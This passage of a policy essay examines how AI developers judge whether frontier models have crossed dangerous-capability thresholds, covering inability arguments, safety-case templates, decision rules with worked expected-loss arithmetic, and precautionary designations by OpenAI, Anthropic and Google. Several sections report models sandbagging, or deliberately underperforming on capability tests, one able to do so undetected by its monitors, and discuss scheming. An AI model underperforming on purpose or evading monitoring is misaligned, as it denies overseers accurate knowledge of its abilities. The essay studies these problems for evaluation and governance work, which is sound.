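At 20%, sandbagging cancels more than half of the improvement from better elicitation. Larger budgets and better tools wouldn't recover that loss, because they help only when the model isn't sandbagging. Published evidence doesn't establish which row applies to Astra. The lower rows seem hard to justify, because nobody has reported Astra sandbagging a dangerous-capability test without being asked to, but a developer can't use its monitors to defend the top row either.

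Training looks like the best available remedy for sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably identify which ones, even with access to the models' internal workings. Better prompting was also unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance.

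The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models, so a rise in score doesn't prove a model had been hiding something. This is a serious drawback for catching deceptive models, but a smaller one for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. If one example is enough to make a model capable, the developer should probably treat it as capable whatever the reason for its earlier score.

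Researchers had trained these models to underperform, and the method might work differently on a model that came to do so by itself. The method also requires a correct demonstration, which nobody can supply for an attack or a pathogen that has yet to be devised, so at the Critical level testers can use it only on proxies. OpenAI reports that it used methods including scaffolding and prompting in Astra's tests, and that others, including further training, might bring out more capability. Astra's low scores on the Critical biology tests would be more convincing if OpenAI reported that they stayed low after further training.

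### What it takes to argue that a model cannot

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation companies have long written them. Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI and gave the name inability argument to the claim that a model couldn't cause unacceptable harm even with every restriction removed. They compare such a model to a robber who can't steal a diamond because he is an infant. Nobody has to guard the diamond or trust the robber. In simplified form, the argument has five premises:

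1. A team that is about as inventive as real attackers has identified the pathways to harm, and each requires certain abilities.
2. The proxy tasks cover those abilities, so a model that fails the proxies can't follow the pathways.
3. The model fails the proxies even after training, and the training was good enough to bring out what it can do.
4. The model will keep failing as it learns from use, or as people modify it or build better tools around it.
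5. There is a margin of safety to allow for mistakes in the other premises.

Testers can measure how far a model is from the threshold by giving it easier versions of the task. A model that fails even those is further away than one that fails only the full task. Sol was close to the threshold in July, because it had got partway to producing working attacks on hardened software.

A failed test supplies evidence for the third premise only. The first premise depends entirely on threat modelling, and without that premise a failure shows nothing in particular. A child who can't turn the cap on a bottle of bleach is safe only if there is no other way to get at the bleach, such as knocking the bottle onto a hard floor. Similarly, Astra's failures on the novel-design tests leave open whether it could make a known agent by itself.

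A negative finding requires a more thorough threat model than a positive one does. A developer can show that a model is dangerous with one pathway that works, but showing that it isn't dangerous takes a list of pathways with no serious omissions and, on each pathway, a necessary step that the model can't do.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument for cyberattacks. Each pathway in the template consists of an actor, a way of causing harm and a target, such as a technical non-expert who attacks critical national infrastructure. If the model fails the tests, this should show that it doesn't make such a person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. The template explicitly divides the overall risk into pathways, which is valid only if the list is complete, and substitutes tests for real attacks, which is valid only if the tests are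 representative. It includes both conditions as claims that need their own evidence, and it also lists "defeaters", or reasons why the argument might fail.

To keep the list manageable, they test the easiest pathways, reasoning that a model that can't help with a basic attack probably can't help with a sophisticated one. This is sensible for people, who usually learn the basics first, but models' abilities follow the order of difficulty less closely, as the results on Irregular's Medium and Hard challenges showed.

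Goemans and colleagues don't try to prove that a model can't carry out attacks unlike any seen before, because nobody can list such attacks in advance. Their template instead relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and a response plan. That was a fair compromise in 2024, when no release of a language model had led to a novel cyberattack. It doesn't help much with OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns novel attacks and requires safeguards during development.

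*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) later divided the argument into a set of red lines that the model must not be able to cross, though only as an illustration. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni et al., 2024) distinguishes a model that is unable to scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals of its own, from one that is unable to do harm even if it schemes. Evidence that a model is unable to scheme would address much of the worry about sandbagging. OpenAI's results make that evidence harder to find for Astra, which can evidently underperform without its monitors detecting it.

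*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) blurs the distinction between a model that can't cause harm and one that refuses to. In its example of an argument from a model's internal limits, the claim is that the system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", but the evidence is training that makes the model refuse. Refusal is a safeguard that someone may bypass or train away, so it belongs in an argument about how well the developer controls the model. A developer who presents it as inability has tested whether the model refuses rather than what it can do.

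Clymer and colleagues thought that inability arguments could be strong but would not last, since a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. OpenAI can no longer make the argument for Astra in cybersecurity but still relies on it at the Critical level in biology. While developers use such arguments, Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case". They take the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which proposed that reviewers concentrate on finding possible failures. For an AI model, the outside team would look for a pathway the developer had left out, or a way to improve the model's performance on a test it had failed. One success would refute the claim of inability. If the team honestly tried to prove the developer wrong and failed, that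 would be better evidence for the claim than another low score on the developer's own tests.

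## Deciding when the evidence is inconclusive

Even the most careful testing usually leaves some chance that a model is dangerous. The developer then has to choose whether to release it, restrict it or test it further.

The parent in the kitchen has a similar choice about locking the bleach away. One parent might fit a lock only if there is a route to the shelf and the child has shown that they can climb it. A more cautious parent would fit a lock if either condition holds, for example if the child climbs well but there is no obvious route. A third option is to fit the lock as soon as there is a route, and remove it only after good evidence that the child can't manage the climb. For an AI model, the third option means presuming that the model has crossed the threshold once someone has specified a plausible pathway, unless the developer can show that the model can't follow it.

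### How often each rule goes wrong

Suppose a developer assesses many cases, each pairing a model with a proposed pathway to severe harm. A case is dangerous if the pathway is real and the model can follow it. Using invented numbers, suppose the pathway test is positive for 95% of dangerous cases and 40% of safe ones, because plausible pathways are easy to write. The ability test is positive for 60% of dangerous cases, since capable models often fail tests, and for 5% of safe ones.

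We also assume that the tests make their errors independently, meaning that among dangerous cases, and likewise among safe ones, the result of one test doesn't affect the chance of a positive result on the other. A developer that requires positive results on both tests restricts 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of dangerous cases and 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of safe ones. If one positive result is enough, a dangerous case goes unrestricted only when both tests miss it, so the developer restricts 1 − 0.05 × 0.40 = 98% of dangerous cases and 1 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 43% of safe ones.

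The presumption's results depend on how well the developer can show inability. If the developer can do so for 70% of safe cases, and wrongly does so for 5% of dangerous ones, the presumption restricts 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% of dangerous cases and 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% of safe ones. The table applies all three rules to 1,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous cases restricted, of 100 | Safe cases restricted, of 900 | Share of restrictions that are unnecessary |
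|---|---|---|---|
| Require both tests | 57 | 18 | 24% |
| Let either test suffice | 98 | 387 | 80% |
| Presume crossed unless inability is shown | 90 | 108 | 54% |

The independence assumption is unrealistic, because testers have no reason to test for a route that the threat model omits. But it makes little difference to the first two rows. However much the errors overlap, the developer restricts between 55% and 60% of dangerous cases if it requires both tests, and between 95% and 100% if it accepts either. The ability test's 60% detection rate matters far more, and real developers don't know that rate.

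How well the presumption works depends on the developer's standard for showing inability. A developer that accepts any failure by the model on an ability test as proof of inability will restrict the same models as one that requires both a plausible pathway and demonstrated ability. If nobody can run a good enough test, as with nuclear weapons, the developer has to restrict every model with a plausible pathway.

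### When a restriction is worth its cost

The best rule depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given all the evidence. Let c be the loss from restricting a model needlessly, such as lost sales and delayed research. Let L be the net loss that a needed restriction avoids, which is the expected harm it prevents minus the losses it causes.

A developer that restricts the model has an expected waste of (1 − p)c. One that doesn't has an expected loss of pL. Restricting is therefore better when pL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

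p > c ÷ (c + L)

If L is nineteen times c, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. In the earlier example, failing a weak test left a 15% chance that the model was dangerous, and failing a better one left 2%. The developer should therefore restrict the model after the weak test but release it after the better one. The decision to release would reverse if there were more than about a 7% chance that a capable model would sandbag, because the remaining probability that the model was dangerous would then be above 5%.

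L is an expected loss, so it is usually much smaller than the loss from the worst outcome. Suppose a catastrophe would cause 100,000 times as much loss as a needless restriction, a dangerous model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to one, and the restriction would prevent half of those catastrophes. The expected loss prevented is 50c. Subtracting the loss from the restriction itself leaves L at 49c, which puts the cut-off at 2%. People who agree about a model's abilities can therefore disagree about restricting it if they differ on how likely anyone is to misuse it.

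The burden of a restriction also varies widely. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for software developers, automated monitors send high-risk requests to a model weaker at cyberattacks, and OpenAI expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported a more burdensome measure, a hold on the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run.

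Different measures are justified at different probabilities of danger. A 3% chance might justify a filter but not a halt to development, so a developer can add restrictions as the probability rises. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, already divides safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

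A developer can also pay for another test. At a 15% chance of danger, with L at 19c, a developer that restricts the model should expect to lose 0.85c. Suppose a further test would be positive for 95% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, and the developer would follow the result. It would then expect to lose about 0.14c through missed dangers and 0.04c through false alarms. The test would be worth up to about two thirds of c if the developer keeps the restriction in place while waiting for the result.

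This table compares the three rules using the same costs. It gives the total cost of both kinds of error over the 1,000 cases, in units of c.

| Rule | L = 2c | L = 19c | L = 100c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require both tests | 104 | 835 | 4,318 |
| Let either test suffice | 391 | 425 | 587 |
| Presume crossed unless inability is shown | 128 | 293 | 1,083 |

With these error rates, requiring both tests has the lowest expected loss only if L is below about 2.7c, and letting either suffice has the lowest only if L is above 36c. Between those values, the presumption has the lowest expected loss. Someone who thinks L is 19c could still defend requiring both tests, but only if they believe the ability test is positive for more than about 90% of dangerous models, rather than the 60% assumed here.

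A developer that trusted its own estimate of p could skip the fixed rules and apply the cut-off directly. They are still useful because outsiders can't check a private estimate, and the developer earns more if the estimate is low.

### Precautionary designations in practice

In published decisions, developers have mostly used something close to the presumption.

| Model | Threshold | What the developer concluded | What it did |
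|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3, Anthropic's third safety level | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections | Applied them |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology | Had no definitive evidence of a crossing | Applied High safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity | Could not rule out a crossing | Applied High safeguards |
| Astra, 7 August 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Could not rule out a crossing | Paused work that didn't meet stricter controls |
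| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Google's first levels for cyberattacks and for biological information | Could not rule out that the model was approaching them | Added safeguards |

OpenAI's written procedure doesn't quite match its practice. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group can determine that a model has crossed a threshold, determine that it hasn't, or recommend a deep dive. There is no determination for a model that might have crossed. The framework does call for staff to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross, and it requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. The later governance framework describes OpenAI's past use of the precautionary designation but doesn't commit OpenAI to using it.

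ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, had mixed results on biology tests. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that it scored below the median expert on errors in published laboratory procedures. On the tacit-knowledge test, it beat the 80th percentile of individual experts but not the experts' combined answers. It also beat the human average on the virology questions, but so did every other model tested, including the older GPT-4o.

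Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the model. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes in its advice that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. This is weak evidence that the model has reached a threshold about novices, who would be less able to notice such mistakes.

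OpenAI acted because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each recent improvement looked minor, but together they could take a model past it. This reasoning is a good safeguard against a weakness of relative capability assessments, which could let a developer approve one small step after another indefinitely. But the reasoning does not identify which step crosses the threshold, and it would apply equally to every later model. OpenAI used nearly the same wording for GPT-5 that August.

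An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said that he couldn't be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". His position is justified if the burden of the safeguards was small compared with the harm they might prevent. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to classify the model without definitive evidence.

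### Three canaries for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had a clearer basis for its first precautionary designation in cybersecurity. For the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm by the two routes in its High threshold. Each attack had required three skills: finding advanced, exploitable flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to increase the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose one benchmark for each skill and set a "canary" threshold on each.

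GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three benchmarks. OpenAI called passing them necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because they lacked features of real attacks, such as defenders who might notice the intruder. But the model had passed every test that could have ruled the capability out, so OpenAI treated it as High.

This procedure is cautious about models that pass all three canaries but much less cautious about models that fail one. If each benchmark independently failed 10% of capable models by mistake, 27% of capable models would fail at least one (1 − 0.9³), and OpenAI could then treat them as below High. The list of necessary skills also comes from attacks by people, and a model that can try the same attack a thousand times may not need to be as consistent as a human intruder.

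The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. It scored 87% on the benchmark OpenAI uses for that skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. Any fixed cut-off will sometimes separate two nearly identical models. The problem is that OpenAI treated the lower score as a reason not to apply the safeguards, when it was hardly better evidence of inability than the higher score.

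In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The system card says only that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Someone who read Altman's post would have wrongly thought that OpenAI had demonstrated this capability.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4 as a precaution two months before OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections, but expected that a near-future model might. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on important tests. Anthropic wrote in its report on the decision that it therefore could not rule out the need for ASL-3, though it had not determined that the model required it. It did rule out the need for the next level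 of protection, so at that level it still relied on an inability argument.

Anthropic noted in its announcement that acting early let it develop and test the protections before it needed them. This benefit lowers c, because a company that restricts a safe model wastes some money but also learns whether its filters work and can use them on the next model.

A precautionary designation can leave it unclear which commitments apply. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had, and wondered whether the distinction meant that Anthropic had technically not broken an earlier commitment. A developer could prevent this confusion by writing into its policy that a precautionary designation has all the consequences of a confirmed one, or by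 listing the exceptions.

Evidence of a dangerous ability doesn't always lead to a designation. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could give significant help to well-resourced attackers but remained below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These judgments are compatible because a team with money and expertise could get a lot of help with known weapons and still be unable to create a new one. But "significant help" and "enough help to create something new" differ only in degree and are close together, so the decision depended as much on where Anthropic had set the threshold as on what the model could do.

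Google's wording for Gemini 4 Argon is the most heavily qualified. In its safety report, quoted by Mowshowitz, Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". OpenAI and Anthropic had said they couldn't rule out their models crossing a threshold, whereas Google said only that it couldn't rule out its model approaching one. This sets a lower bar for acting, which is good for safety, but it gives readers very little information, since almost any leading model might be approaching some threshold.

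Google can act on such a weak finding because it doesn't wait for a model to cross a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying safeguards before a model reaches its critical levels, then explicitly determining whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added another set, called tracked capability levels. Under this approach, the developer mainly has to judge whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is tolerable, and it can do so without settling exactly what the model can do. However, that judgment depends on uncertain estimates of both the model's ability and how well the safeguards work.

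### Who decides, and by what standard

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, so the people who judge the evidence owe their positions to the people who would bear the commercial cost of a restriction. Leadership can act without the group, and the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

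OpenAI's standard is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, with no probability attached. Some of this flexibility is necessary, since a fixed formula would have given full weight to Astra's perfect score on browser flaws that it may have memorised. Mowshowitz sees all the leading companies moving towards holistic assessment. He thinks it works if a company has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules, and fails completely otherwise. He finds the companies' decisions so far reasonable but says that none of them is willing to commit itself to anything.

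In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman identifies two places where a number would help. He notes that the High threshold in biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, and evidence can't settle a claim that vague. He also argues that, because tests give only a lower bound on ability, a developer should add a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would reveal. OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't mention one, and its 2026 governance framework refers to "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size.

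Other companies are no more precise. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who has the final say.

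The law so far relies on these same frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. It is legally unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. When the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, it enforces whatever standard of proof the framework contains. If that standard is a holistic judgment, a regulator will struggle to show that the developer broke it.

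OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to explain how it meets these requirements. The framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This severity bar is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, so it covers many more pathways. The word "foreseeable" is also closer to the pathway test than to the ability test. But OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that a model is below a threshold before releasing it.

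A law could borrow the standards of proof that courts already use, but they would fit badly. In many civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not, a cut-off of 50%. If the aim is to minimize expected harm, that cut-off is right only if a needless restriction is as bad as a missed danger. A developer that acted only when 95% sure of danger would be treating a needless restriction as nineteen times as bad. These standards suit cases where a defendant may lose money or liberty, whereas a company that restricts a safe model can lift the restriction later.

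### The case for requiring both

The best argument for requiring both tests is that plausible pathways are easy to write. If a pathway alone is enough to justify restrictions, whoever writes the most frightening scenario has a lot of power over what developers may release. In the example above, four out of five restrictions are unnecessary when either test suffices. Direct evidence of ability gives a company and anyone who disagrees with it something definite to examine.

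This objection is strong against letting either test suffice but weaker against the presumption, because the developer can remove the restriction by showing that the model lacks the capability. More than half of the restrictions would still be unnecessary at first. How much that matters depends on how burdensome each one is and how quickly further testing can correct the mistake.

The downsides of restriction are a more serious concern at the Critical level, where OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development. Restricting cyber models can also reduce safety, because people who repair software need the same abilities as people who attack it. If a restriction prevents defenders from finding flaws before a rival's model does, L shrinks and could become negative, in which case the restriction would make things worse even if the model is dangerous.

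Developers can reduce this problem by restricting some users and not others. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI combined monitoring with "trusted access", which gives approved users more of the advanced capabilities. Restricting users doesn't help when the danger is the model's own behaviour during development. In August, however, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new security controls, which was less drastic than stopping everything while it gathered evidence.

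Another argument is that repeated precautionary designations could make thresholds less credible. If companies keep designating models without showing that any of them has crossed the threshold, the label may come to mean little more than that a model is recent. OpenAI began designating models High in biology as a precaution in July 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same designation in November 2026. No trial in those sixteen months established that any of these models could enable a novice to make a biological weapon. Staff and customers may start to regard the safeguards as a formality, and could mistake a later warning based on real evidence for another precaution.

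Companies can solve this problem without delaying the safeguards. They could publish two labels, "shown" and "not ruled out", with the same protections for both. They could also set a date for reviewing a precautionary designation and name the evidence that would lead them to lift it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI moved from one label to the other in 25 days, so outsiders could see that the evidence had changed. A review date matters more in biology because the most useful evidence would come from a trial with novices, which takes far longer.

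### The case against requiring both

Severe harm may be irreversible. A developer can remove restrictions that prove needless, but nobody can recall a released pathogen or the downloaded copies of a model. Stelling and colleagues contrast AI with aviation and other industries that improved their safety by learning from accidents. If the first AI accident could be global, waiting for proof before restricting a model may leave no opportunity to learn.

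Irreversibility raises L but doesn't make it infinite. If L were a thousand times c, the cut-off would be about 0.1%. If a developer began with a 30% estimate and a test then found no dangerous capability, the estimate would fall below the cut-off only if the test missed no more than about one capable model in 400. Existing tests miss far more than that, so the developer would have to restrict every model with a plausible pathway, including many safe ones. People who rely on irreversibility therefore still need to estimate how likely the harm is, because without that estimate their argument would justify stopping almost anything.

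For some harms, such as the release of an engineered virus, the decisive test of ability would itself be unacceptable. If "direct evidence" means a demonstration of the complete chain, a biological threshold that requires both a plausible pathway and demonstrated ability can never take effect before an attack. Complete tests are possible in cybersecurity, but they can also cause harm, as when the breach of Hugging Face began during one.

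Defenders of requiring both can reply that evidence from proxies should count. In terms of the earlier figures, they could loosen the ability test so that it is positive for 85% of dangerous models instead of 60%, but also for 20% of safe ones instead of 5%. A developer requiring both would then restrict 81% of dangerous cases and 8% of safe ones. With L at 19c, the total cost over the 1,000 cases would fall from 835c to about 438c, which is still more than the 293c under the presumption. As they accept more indirect evidence, their rule also becomes more like a precautionary designation in practice.

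A laboratory trial with novices also takes far longer than companies usually wait before releasing a finished model. A developer that kept releasing models until a trial came back positive would be several generations past the tested model by the time the result arrived. Regular trials would help, but between trials the developer would still need a rule for models that nobody has fully tested.

The rule also affects how hard developers look for dangerous capabilities. If restrictions require proof of ability, a company that runs weak tests, or none, can keep selling its model unrestricted, and good elicitation can only cost it money. Under the presumption, an untested model stays restricted, so the company has a reason to pay for a rigorous test and let outsiders confirm the result. But the presumption also tempts developers to avoid it by declaring a threat model immature or never writing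 one down. It therefore works only if outsiders can also propose pathways that the company has to address.
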